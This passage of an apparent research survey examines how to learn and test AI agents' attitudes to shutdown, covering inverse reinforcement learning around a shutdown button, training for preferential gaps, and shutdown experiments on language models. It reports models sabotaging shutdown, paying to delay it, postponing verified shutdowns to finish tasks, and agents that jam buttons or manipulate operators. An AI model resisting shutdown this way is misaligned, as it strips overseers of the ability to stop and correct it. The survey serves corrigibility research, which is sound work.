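| | Accepts shutdown | Thinks the button is disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of shutdown if it leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward for leaving the button alone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reward for jamming it | −2 | −2 |
| Reward for each step spent shut down | 1 | −9 |
| Value of working | 10 | 10 |
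| Value of being shut down | 10 | −90 |
| How often it leaves the button alone | 95% | 95% |

A learner might reject the shaped reward of 45.95 for leaving a button alone as implausible. The second column of this table has no such odd value, because its rewards for leaving the button alone and for jamming it match those in the first column. The demonstrator would lose the false belief if they saw shutdown follow half the time. The belief is more plausible where shutdowns are rare, or where people give demonstrations in a simulator and know that nothing will really switch off.

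The same equation can recover beliefs if the rewards are known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of how professional tennis players think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. The researchers could reasonably assume that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer those beliefs from the players' choices of direction.

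Nobody has a comparable measure of the reward for shutdown, and even knowing that reward might not be enough to infer the demonstrator's beliefs. If a learner knew that each step spent shut down was worth −9 to the demonstrator, it could infer from the 95% that the demonstrator put the chance of shutdown at zero. But if each step was worth 1, working and being shut down would be equally valuable, and the 95% would be consistent with any belief. So this method can't recover what an indifferent demonstrator expects the button to do.

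### Observing demonstrators in several environments

Cao and colleagues also proved that a learner can recover a reward function up to a constant from two demonstrators who share it, if their discount factors or the dynamics they face differ enough.

In the example, raising the chance that leaving the button alone leads to shutdown from 0.5 to 0.9 is enough. A demonstrator with the rewards in the h = 100 column would then jam the button almost every time, and one with the rewards in the h = −100 column would leave it alone 99.9% of the time. If the frequency stays at 95%, working and being shut down must be equally valuable, because otherwise the extra shutdowns would change how attractive it is to leave the button alone. Comparing a patient demonstrator with an impatient one would also work here.

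The environments must differ substantially, because the calculation magnifies errors. Suppose the true frequency stays at 95%, but is 94.5% in the learner's sample from the second environment. If the chance of shutdown has risen to 0.9, the learner will estimate that working is about 2.4 units better than being shut down. If it has risen only to 0.51, the same sampling error will produce an estimated difference of about 60 units.

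More seriously, the demonstrators must know that the dynamics have changed. Someone who thinks the button is disconnected will keep leaving it alone 95% of the time, whatever the actual chance of shutdown. The learner will infer that this person is indifferent, although they value working 100 units more than being shut down.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how a learner can calculate whether the condition holds before collecting any data. In a 100-square grid where moves sometimes went in an unintended direction, two experts facing different amounts of noise were enough to recover the reward function up to a constant.

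They also proved that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. A shutdown button pressed by a random device is another example. Adding 100 to the reward in every state where the button is pressed would not change any expert's choices, because no action makes a press more or less likely. The demonstrations therefore can't show how good or bad the expert thinks a press is, even if the device presses the button more often in some environments than in others.

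A reward function that is partly wrong can still be useful. Rolland and colleagues added wind to the grid, which pushed the agent one extra square in a random direction. They couldn't recover the reward function, but an agent trained on a reward learned from four experts, each facing a different distribution of wind, behaved optimally under a new distribution. They also proved a general theorem that a learned reward is guaranteed to work in a new environment exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow the reward down any further. For a shutdown button, this suggests that demonstrations with several random devices could prepare an agent for another random device, but not for a button it can jam, because an expert's choices about jamming would reveal more about the reward.

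Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the experimenter design the environments. Their method assumes that rewards depend only on the condition and that the agent always acts optimally. The experimenter first pairs up the conditions and lets the agent choose which of each pair to stay in. Each experiment eliminates half the candidates for the best condition, and the same procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then lets the agent choose, in every other condition, between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 16 conditions, the method takes 15 experiments: four to find the best, four to find the worst and seven to place all the others to within 1% of the range between them.

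Such experiments could measure the value of shutdown directly, but an agent that is really shut down can't choose to leave, so the experimenter would have to offer the gamble beforehand. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter can change an agent's environment at will. They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only move walls in a maze. The largest reward was 10, and the best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square, so they recommend choosing a series of mazes.

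### Simplicity does not separate mistakes from values

Demonstrators can make mistakes other than holding a false belief about a button. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behavior, including biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior if the planner is strange enough. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because the planner may be strange in all of them.

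One might hope that the simplest combination of planner and reward would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination. Consider a person who always accepts shutdown when asked. Three combinations are very short:

- The planner ignores rewards and always accepts, and the reward is always 0.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and accepting is worth 1.
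- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and accepting is worth −1.

Each of these is only slightly longer than a description of the behavior itself. Any combination that reproduces the behavior must contain about that much information, so none can be much shorter. A sensible account of a person would be longer because it would also have to record which parts of the behavior are mistakes. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of any account, so "wants to accept shutdown and usually manages to" is about as simple as "wants to resist shutdown and usually fails to".

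One possible reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the sensible account would be the shortest in some languages. They limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a notion that nobody has defined satisfactorily. But to pick a language because it favors the sensible account, a developer would already have to know which account is sensible.

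A second reply is that human biases make the best use of limited computing power in the environment where people evolved, so we could work out which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that doing so seems extremely difficult in practice, and that the approach wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly what evolution selected for.

Developers could also learn the planner separately from the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the impossibility result covers learning both together from a single stream of behavior. They contrast this with work by Shah and colleagues, who learned the two in separate steps, though with significant practical difficulties. Developers might study the mistakes demonstrators make on tasks with known goals, then correct for those mistakes when interpreting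 behavior around a shutdown button. They would have to assume that people make the same mistakes in both settings.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", which they can't get from observation alone. People seem to share some of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Even the weak assumption that demonstrators are trying to get what they want lets us dismiss the hypothesis that a demonstrator wants to resist shutdown but always fails. It doesn't help with false beliefs, though, because a demonstrator who thinks the button is disconnected is also trying to get what they want.

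### Which ambiguities matter for later use

Several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations. Skalse and Abate proved that, for the standard models of how demonstrators choose, this ambiguity is harmless if the agent will face the same dynamics and discount factor as the demonstrator. An agent trained on any column of the shaping table would therefore behave well around the original button. Skalse and Abate found no such guarantee for new environments, and they found that a slightly wrong assumption about the dynamics or the discount factor can cause very large errors in the learned reward.

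They separate two sources of ambiguity, which have different effects when the button changes. In the h = 100 column, the demonstrator gets a fixed bonus of 45 for leaving the button alone, but it could instead get a bonus of 90 whenever a shutdown happens. The two bonuses are equal on average while shutdown follows half the time, so the demonstrations can't distinguish them. If leaving the button alone always led to shutdown, it would still be worth 0.95 + 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9.95 with the shutdown bonus, as before, but only 0.95 + 45 − 0.9 × 90 = −35.05 with the fixed bonus.

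The payment of 90 offsets the unpleasantness of shutdown only for an agent with the original discount factor. If developers train a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, it will value being shut down forever at −9/(1 − 0.99) = −900, so it will jam the button despite the payment.

Some algorithms try to separate the reward from the shaping term so that the reward will carry over to new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. Pure imitation failed completely, but the robot learned to crawl when it used a reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only under strict conditions. In particular, rewards must not depend on actions, and each action must have a single predictable result. A button that operators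 press half the time violates the second condition.

### When the button works differently in deployment

The next table shows how often an agent trained on each column of the shaping table would leave the button alone, if its choices are noisy in the same way as the demonstrator's.

| Learned reward | Shutdown follows half the time, as in the demonstrations | Shutdown always follows | Shutdown never follows |
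|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| h = 100 | 95% | Almost never | Almost always |
| h = −100 | 95% | 99.9% | Almost never |

The agent with h = 100 resists shutdown when the button becomes fully reliable. The agent with h = −100 jams a button that does nothing, because it has learned to dislike leaving buttons alone, and doing so no longer leads to a shutdown that would make up for it. Tests with the original button would not reveal either problem.

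Developers may also treat shutdown differently in training than the learner did. The multi-environment theorems recover rewards only up to a constant. This constant doesn't affect the agent's behavior if the agent keeps collecting rewards after shutdown, but many training programs end the run there. Suppose the learner has added 10 to every reward in the h = 0 column, so that leaving the button alone earns 10.95 and jamming it earns 8. If the agent gets nothing after a shutdown, jamming the button at every step is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80, while leaving it alone once and jamming it from then on is worth 10.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 80 = 46.95. The agent therefore jams the button, even though the learner made no error about the demonstrator.

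Correctly learning a demonstrator's reward function can lead to an agent that resists shutdown. Suppose the learner infers that the demonstrator who thinks the button is disconnected would lose 9 at every step spent shut down, and this is true. Developers then train an agent on that reward and give it an accurate model of the button. The agent jams the button, because jamming it at every step is worth −20 and leaving it alone once is worth about −49. If the learner had wrongly assumed that the demonstrator understood the button and didn't mind being shut down, the agent would have left it alone 95% of the time.

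## Experiments that record choices: shutdown tests and estimated preferences

Developers who have trained an agent on a learned reward still need to test whether it accepts shutdown. Most tests so far have recorded only the agent's choices. These tests measure how often an agent complies under particular conditions, and a good control can rule out one or two explanations, but the results usually still fit several combinations of beliefs and values.

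### Agents trained to have no preference about when they shut down

Thornley's second theorem implies that an agent without preferential gaps will rarely be indifferent to shutdown. An agent with such gaps has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained agents to have gaps about how long they run. Their target is a condition called POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one complete run up to shutdown:

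- The agent prefers some runs to others of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

They define preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each.

An experimenter can tell a preferential gap from indifference by slightly improving one option. Suppose an agent always takes two coins over one when the runs are equally long, but chooses at random between a short run with one coin and a long run with one coin. If it still chooses at random after the experimenter adds a second coin to the long run, it has a preferential gap. Any agent that meets POST must have gaps of this kind.

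The experiments used a *gridworld*, a small maze where an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one, so an ordinary reward teaches the agent to press the button. To prevent this, Thornley and colleagues had the agent repeat the maze 64 times without remembering earlier attempts, and paid it less for run lengths it had already used often. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

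λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where n is the number of earlier attempts of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. If the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts, the best long run now earns 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9 and the best short run earns 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11. The agent can't deliberately alternate because it doesn't know what it did before. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy is to choose each length equally often at random and then collect as much as possible.

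*Neutrality* ranges from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The trained agents scored 0.9945 for neutrality (a split of about 54 to 46) and 0.900 for usefulness. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.199 for neutrality (choosing one length about 97% of the time) and 0.936 for usefulness.

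An advanced AI system's developers may not know m, the most the system could achieve in a run of a given length. In a variant that didn't divide by m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the coin for one length was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the coin for the other.

These agents clearly learned to vary the length of their runs, but the evidence for preferential gaps is weaker. In one maze, agents always chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, and chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. Agents in another maze chose at random between a long and a short run, each with a coin worth 1. A single agent that made all these choices would have a preferential gap, but Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each maze. Dividing by m gives the best run of each length the same basic reward, so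 each agent may simply have been indifferent between the options in its own maze.

### Paying to change the time of shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses run lengths at random would generally not resist shutdown, though one might expect it to do so half the time. They reason that in the wider world nearly every option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, and that resisting usually means giving something up. An agent with no preference between run lengths should not give anything up to make one more likely, just as someone happy to let a coin toss decide between two options has no reason to pay to bias the coin. The researchers call this argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

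Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with the same kind of reward on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 others. The networks' neutrality was about 0.75, and their usefulness was 11% or 18% higher than that of networks trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. A later account of the paper adds two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a typical training prompt, the model could deliver a policy memo scoring 7 by the default shutdown time or ask for more time and deliver one scoring 10. On new tasks, the average probability of choosing the longer run fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% afterwards for Qwen, and from 78.9% to 50.2% for Llama.

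The same account describes 500 further prompts that tested whether the models would give something up to influence shutdown. In one, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. The speech will score 4 if the model is shut down early, which has a 60% chance, and 9 if it is shut down late, which has a 40% chance. The model can start a process that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 70% but lowers both scores by 1.

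| How the model compares the options | Leave the chances alone | Start the process |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the expected score | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5 |
| Ignores the probability of each length | 4 + 9 = 13 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| Thinks the process won't change the chances | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.0 |

Training was meant to make the models compare options as in the second row. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.620 to 0.297 for Qwen and from 0.418 to 0.227 for Llama. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely answer on more than half the prompts for both models. Afterwards, it was the most likely answer on 0.6% of prompts for Qwen and on none for Llama. This is a large change, given that the training prompts never offered a way to alter the chances of shutdown. But the theory predicts that the models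 will refuse every time, and Qwen still gives something up to delay shutdown about three times in ten.

Three sets of control prompts help explain the change. In the first, the process raised the score for both an early and a late shutdown. Qwen favored starting it, but Llama was reluctant to. Llama may therefore have learned a general aversion to influencing shutdown. In the second, the process left the scores unchanged, and Qwen was close to indifferent. In the third, the process lowered both scores and the expected score, and Qwen leaned against starting it.

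Qwen's answers on the controls also fit a model that doubts the process will work. Such a model would start the process when doing so raised both scores, refuse when it lowered them, and have no preference when it left them unchanged. Cullen and colleagues note that an agent with the intended preferences acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect the probability of shutdown. The training may therefore have changed how Qwen values an early shutdown or how far it believes the prompt's description of the process, and its choices don't show which.

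### The math-problem test

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran the best-known shutdown test on language models, in which asking for the next math problem triggers a shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reply to the first results, reports that OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when told beforehand to allow it. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted less often.

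The Google DeepMind researchers suspected that the instructions were unclear about which one took priority, because the user had asked for both the math problems and the shutdown. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes in each condition.

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
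| Advance instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| No conflict: the shutdown comes after the math is finished | 100% |

The 7% compliance rate makes resistance look more common than it was. The researchers counted any response except immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, so the other 93% includes episodes in which the model tried to save its results or submit its answers early. Gemini also sometimes did nothing because it mistook this for the way to accept shutdown, and the clearest instructions corrected the mistake. With those instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in over 500 samples.

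Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and agreed that it worked less well than DeepMind's. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note that most models in Schlatter and colleagues' study resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence.

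Google DeepMind concludes that the original test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. This seems right, because a model that aims only to do what its user most wants might resist shutdown if it believes the user cares more about the math. Clearer instructions correct that belief, and the resistance disappears. But the results would be the same for a model that values finishing the math at 5 and following an explicit order about priorities at 6. This second model does have a motive to resist, and it would resist if it valued the math above 6 or if nobody gave the order.

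A commenter on the reply similarly objected that the models do reason that staying on would help them finish, but currently give more weight to explicit instructions. Developers, the commenter argued, can't write an instruction for every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers answered that the experiment shows only a narrow kind of reasoning, in which the model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt a particular assignment, and gives no evidence that models seek to preserve themselves in general. The commenter rejected this distinction because a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to more and more tasks. They disagree mainly about what future models will do, which these episodes can't settle.

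It is also unclear whether Gemini believed that a shutdown would happen. In a third of the non-compliant episodes without an advance instruction, Gemini considered in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. There were fewer non-compliant episodes with an advance instruction, but Gemini considered this possibility in 89% of them. Perfect compliance when told of a replacement is reassuring only to the extent that the model took the replacement seriously.

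### Shutdown requests in the middle of real work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a shutdown request inserted into a recording of an agent at work. It used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions between developers and coding assistants from the SWE-chat dataset. Testing seven models with six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording made 63,000 trials. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its authorized operator.

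Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In an earlier set of runs, Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as plain text that the model had no way to check. They also hid requests in files and query results that the model read while working, and in those cases it was supposed to carry on. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

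| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

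Fable 5 looks far less willing to shut down than Gemini in runs without the signature check, but it complied every time when the check was included. Much of its non-compliance without the check was therefore probably caution about where the request came from, which also fits its record with planted requests. The runs with the check also included a reminder about it, so the check may not account for the whole difference. Gemini rarely failed to comply without the check, partly because it was ready to shut down for anyone.

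Doubt about the source can't explain all of the non-compliance, since 60.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". An automated classifier sorted the models' stated reasons. On SWE-chat, 25.8% of non-compliant responses put the task first and 20.7% called the request suspicious. On SWE-bench, 52.1% gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels don't establish why the model didn't comply. Some of the failures may not be resistance, since 18.5% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

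On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, and from 1.6% to 6.1% for DeepSeek. Models also claimed more often near the end that they had almost finished. We would expect this if they valued completing their work, but also if they believed that the operator would rather have the finished work than an immediate stop. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance instead fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, mostly because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious.

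The SWE-chat recordings from real developers were also harder to recognize as tests. Two other language models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, their estimates averaged 0.788 for SWE-chat, 0.948 for SWE-bench and 0.975 for Terminal-Bench. Transcripts of genuine use averaged 0.807, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial than ordinary work. The tested models themselves may have given different estimates.

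A perfect score would still not show that a model is indifferent to shutdown. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant. So would Soares and colleagues' plain compound agent, which shuts down after every press but may jam the button beforehand. *ShutdownMod* tests what a model does after the request arrives. In the formal models, that behavior depends on how the agent ranks outcomes within the pressed state, not on how much it values that state compared with the unpressed one.

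A test that offers a model points for accepting shutdown comes closer to measuring how it compares the two states. In a prompt from *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown, with its length ranked from 0 to 10. A model that chooses 2 gives up one point to avoid the shutdown. If it believes the shutdown will happen with probability p and dislikes it by D points, it will do so when pD is greater than 1. A model that chooses 3 may not mind being shut down, or it may doubt that anyone would really shut it down because of a number game. It may also just be following instructions, since the prompt gives it the goal of maximizing its points.

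### Estimated preferences and the option not to choose

Researchers who estimate a model's preferences usually make it pick one of two options. Utilities fitted to these choices can predict new ones well, but a forced choice doesn't show whether the model had any preference.

Suppose an agent that meets POST chooses between pairs of three options: a short run with one coin, a long run with one coin and a long run with two coins. It always takes two coins over one in a long run, and otherwise chooses at random. No utility function fits this pattern. If a researcher fits the usual noisy-choice model to equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts that the agent will take the two-coin long run over the short run 68% of the time, and the one-coin long run over the short run 32% of the time. The researcher would conclude that the agent cares about when it shuts down, although it split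 its choices evenly between runs of different lengths. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result about people. Someone choosing between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions, and will therefore appear less than fully rational to a machine that learns from those choices.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the format matters. They had 24 language models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, both by comparing the values directly (*stated* preferences) and by choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas (*revealed* preferences). In some versions the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". Mahajan and colleagues then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical order, 0 no relation and −1 reverse order.

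- When the models had to choose in both parts, agreement varied widely. For Llama-3.1-405B it was about 0.2.
- When they could decline to choose between values but not in the dilemmas, agreement rose for most models, to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B.
- When they could decline in both parts, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models.

Given the extra answers, the models declined to choose in 48.2% to 100% of direct value comparisons, depending on the model. The rise in agreement suggests that many forced answers had been close to arbitrary. The fall occurred because too few decisive choices were left to build a reliable ranking. The format also affects whether more capable models look more consistent. Among 16 models with capability scores, the correlation between capability and agreement was −0.2 when all choices were forced and 0.58 when models could decline only in the direct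 comparisons.

An option to decline questions about shutdown would help a tester notice that a model has no settled preference, but it wouldn't explain why. "Equal preference" suggests indifference, while "depends" might mean either a preferential gap or that the model needs more information about the situation, which is a matter of belief. Mahajan and colleagues also used deterministic settings, under which a model normally gives the same answer each time. By Thornley and colleagues' definition, a model that always gives the same forced answer has a preference, even if the other answer was nearly as probable. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* avoids this problem by reading the probability that the model assigns to each answer.

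Reminding models of their stated values did not reliably make their choices match those values. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, a few models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models.

### Coherence tests

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing language models against the axioms of decision theory. Researchers can generate thousands of choice problems and check a model's answers against one another without knowing the right answers. For each test, a theorem guarantees that a model passes if and only if some coherent set of beliefs, values, or both would produce its answers.

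The simplest test checks whether a model's stated probabilities add up to 1. A model that gives a 0.3 chance that its button will be pressed and a 0.8 chance that it won't is incoherent, because they add up to 1.1. If it accepted bets at those odds, someone could sell it a bet on each outcome for a total of 1.1 and pay out only 1 either way. But probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 pass the test, and so do 0.9 and 0.1, whatever the model actually expects.

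Another test checks whether a model's spending is consistent. If the model buys bundle X when it could have afforded Y, it shouldn't buy Y on another occasion when X is cheaper than Y. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four areas, where 1 is perfect consistency, and did better than people in comparable experiments. But the problems involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself.

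The most relevant test uses a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito to check beliefs and values together. The model repeatedly divides a budget, at different prices, between assets that each pay out in only one state. One requirement is that if it buys more of the "pressed" asset and less of the "not pressed" asset than before, the "pressed" asset must not have become relatively more expensive. A model that meets all the requirements chooses as if it had a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for money. Andrews found no published tests of this kind on language models.

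Passing would not reveal the model's beliefs. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.2 to a press and values money equally in both states. Another assigns it probability 0.5 but scales the utility of money by 0.4 after a press and by 1.6 otherwise, like the second agent in the weather example. If the utility of money is logarithmic, an agent divides its budget in proportion to probability times scale. Both models would then spend 20% of their budgets on the "pressed" asset at any prices, and both would pass perfectly. A researcher who treated the fitted probability as the model's belief would report 0.2 for each.

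A model that is indifferent to everything after a press can pass too. Suppose it assigns a press a probability of 0.9 but has no use for money afterwards, so it never buys the "pressed" asset. If neither asset ever costs more than twice as much as the other, its purchases match those of an ordinary investor who puts that probability at 0.01 or 0.001. The test can't distinguish this model from one that assigns a press a very low probability.

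Andrews notes that Echenique and Saito also have a version of the test that allows state-dependent utility. This version is less strict, since it would pass the husband who would become more cautious after his wife's death. But it reveals even less about beliefs, because when utility can vary between states, any positive probabilities will fit the choices of a model that passes. Andrews doesn't claim that the test identifies beliefs, and stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom with a terrible set of beliefs and goals. The tests are useful for finding models whose choices no fixed beliefs and values could explain, because any utility function fitted to such choices would be misleading.

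### Language models that do not maximize expected utility

Some researchers doubt that this theory applies to language models, and the evidence is mixed. Andrews cites a 2025 study which found that larger models mostly behave in line with expected utility, and a 2026 stress test that still found substantial incoherence. Another 2026 study he cites found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though fewer among models that reasoned for longer. The role a model is playing may also matter. In one experiment, telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert made its spending much less consistent. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each test, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles.

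If a model doesn't maximize expected utility, its choices may not fit any pair of probabilities and utilities, and the proof that many pairs fit equally well no longer applies directly. Its beliefs are no easier to find, though, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. That result allows the process that turns values into behavior to be arbitrarily irrational. A model might also accept shutdown because it has learned the rule "stop when asked", without weighing the alternatives. There would then be no attitude to shutdown for a tester to discover. The tester would need to know how the model applies the rule to an unusual request, and past compliance with ordinary requests is limited evidence of that.

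Benavoli and colleagues instead have a machine learn a single score for each act, without trying to split it into belief and value. They don't assume that outcomes have the same value in every state, so the method avoids Savage's problem. It works well for predicting further choices of the same kind. But it would learn the same scores for the two factory agents who would both give up 0.1 units of output for a safe stop, one because it thought a press unlikely and the other because it cared little about stopping safely. If the operators then announced that a press had a probability of 0.5, the scores would be wrong for the first agent, and the machine would have to learn them again.

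Benavoli and colleagues' analysis of shutdown depends on a kind of state-dependent utility. Suppose a task is worth 10 and shutting down has a fixed value, whatever the operator has said. If that value is below 10, the agent will carry on even when the operator tells it to stop. If it is above 10, the agent will shut down even when the operator wants it to work. They conclude that the value of shutting down must depend on the instruction, and that obeying should have *lexical priority* over the task, meaning that no gain on the task can outweigh it. They concede that this is hard to learn from preference data. A tester would also have trouble confirming it, because an agent that values obedience at 2,000 makes the same choices as one with true lexical priority until a task is worth more than 2,000.

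## Experiments that change or measure beliefs as well as choices

To separate a model's beliefs from its values, researchers can ask it for its probabilities, train it to believe something new, or look for its beliefs in its internal activity. Each approach requires an assumption about the belief it measures or sets.

### Asking the model for its probabilities

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Khurram Yamin and three colleagues gave patient descriptions to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition, such as structural heart disease, and in a separate conversation diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The researchers then calculated which penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals would best explain the decisions, given the stated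 probabilities.

Suppose a model can't defer, and let p be its probability that the patient is ill. Diagnosing illness has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm, and ruling it out has an expected loss of p times the loss from a missed illness. If the model acts on the probability it states, and switches from ruling out illness to diagnosing it at a stated probability of 0.2, it must treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it acts on odds four times as high as those it states, the probability it acts on at the switch is 0.5, so it treats the two errors as equally bad.

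The fitted costs and stated probabilities together matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. When the researchers instead used the models' stated costs, the match fell to 24% to 58%. Random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities changed the main cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. This check covers random errors, but not a consistent bias like the fourfold one in the example.

The researchers also tried to set the models' beliefs by adding the correct probability to the prompt. If this had changed only the beliefs, they could have predicted the improvement in each model's decisions by replacing the old probability with the new one and keeping the fitted costs. These predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements. When the researchers fitted the costs again after the change, the correlation rose to 0.75. Models given the probability acted as if deferring had become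 less desirable, so the prompt had changed their apparent values as well. A tester who tells an agent the probability of a button press could also change its apparent values.

### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests the probabilities of illness that a model states, without assuming a particular utility function. It assumes only that utility depends on the decision and the patient's true condition. If a stated probability includes all the information the model has about a patient's condition, adding the model's decision shouldn't improve a prediction of that condition. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3 and diagnoses illness in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 are ill but only 10 of the others are, the model had information that its stated probability left out. The test also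 requires the model's choices to shift toward actions that are better for ill patients as the stated probability rises.

All 16 combinations of model and medical domain failed the information requirement, most by a small margin. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and 15% for Llama. The choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly did not in one. The other six were borderline.

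A model that passed both tests could still be misreporting its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues proved that passing shows only that the model acts like some nearly rational agent that holds the stated belief, and they note that this doesn't rule out deception. Suppose Mr. Smith forecasts many operations and would enjoy money half as much after any patient's death. Under a scoring rule, he would double the odds of survival in every forecast, so that 1/2 becomes 2/3. His forecasts would still contain all the information in his beliefs, because anyone who knew about the doubling could reverse it. His choices would also shift in the right direction as the forecasts rose, so he would pass both tests even though every forecast misstated his belief.

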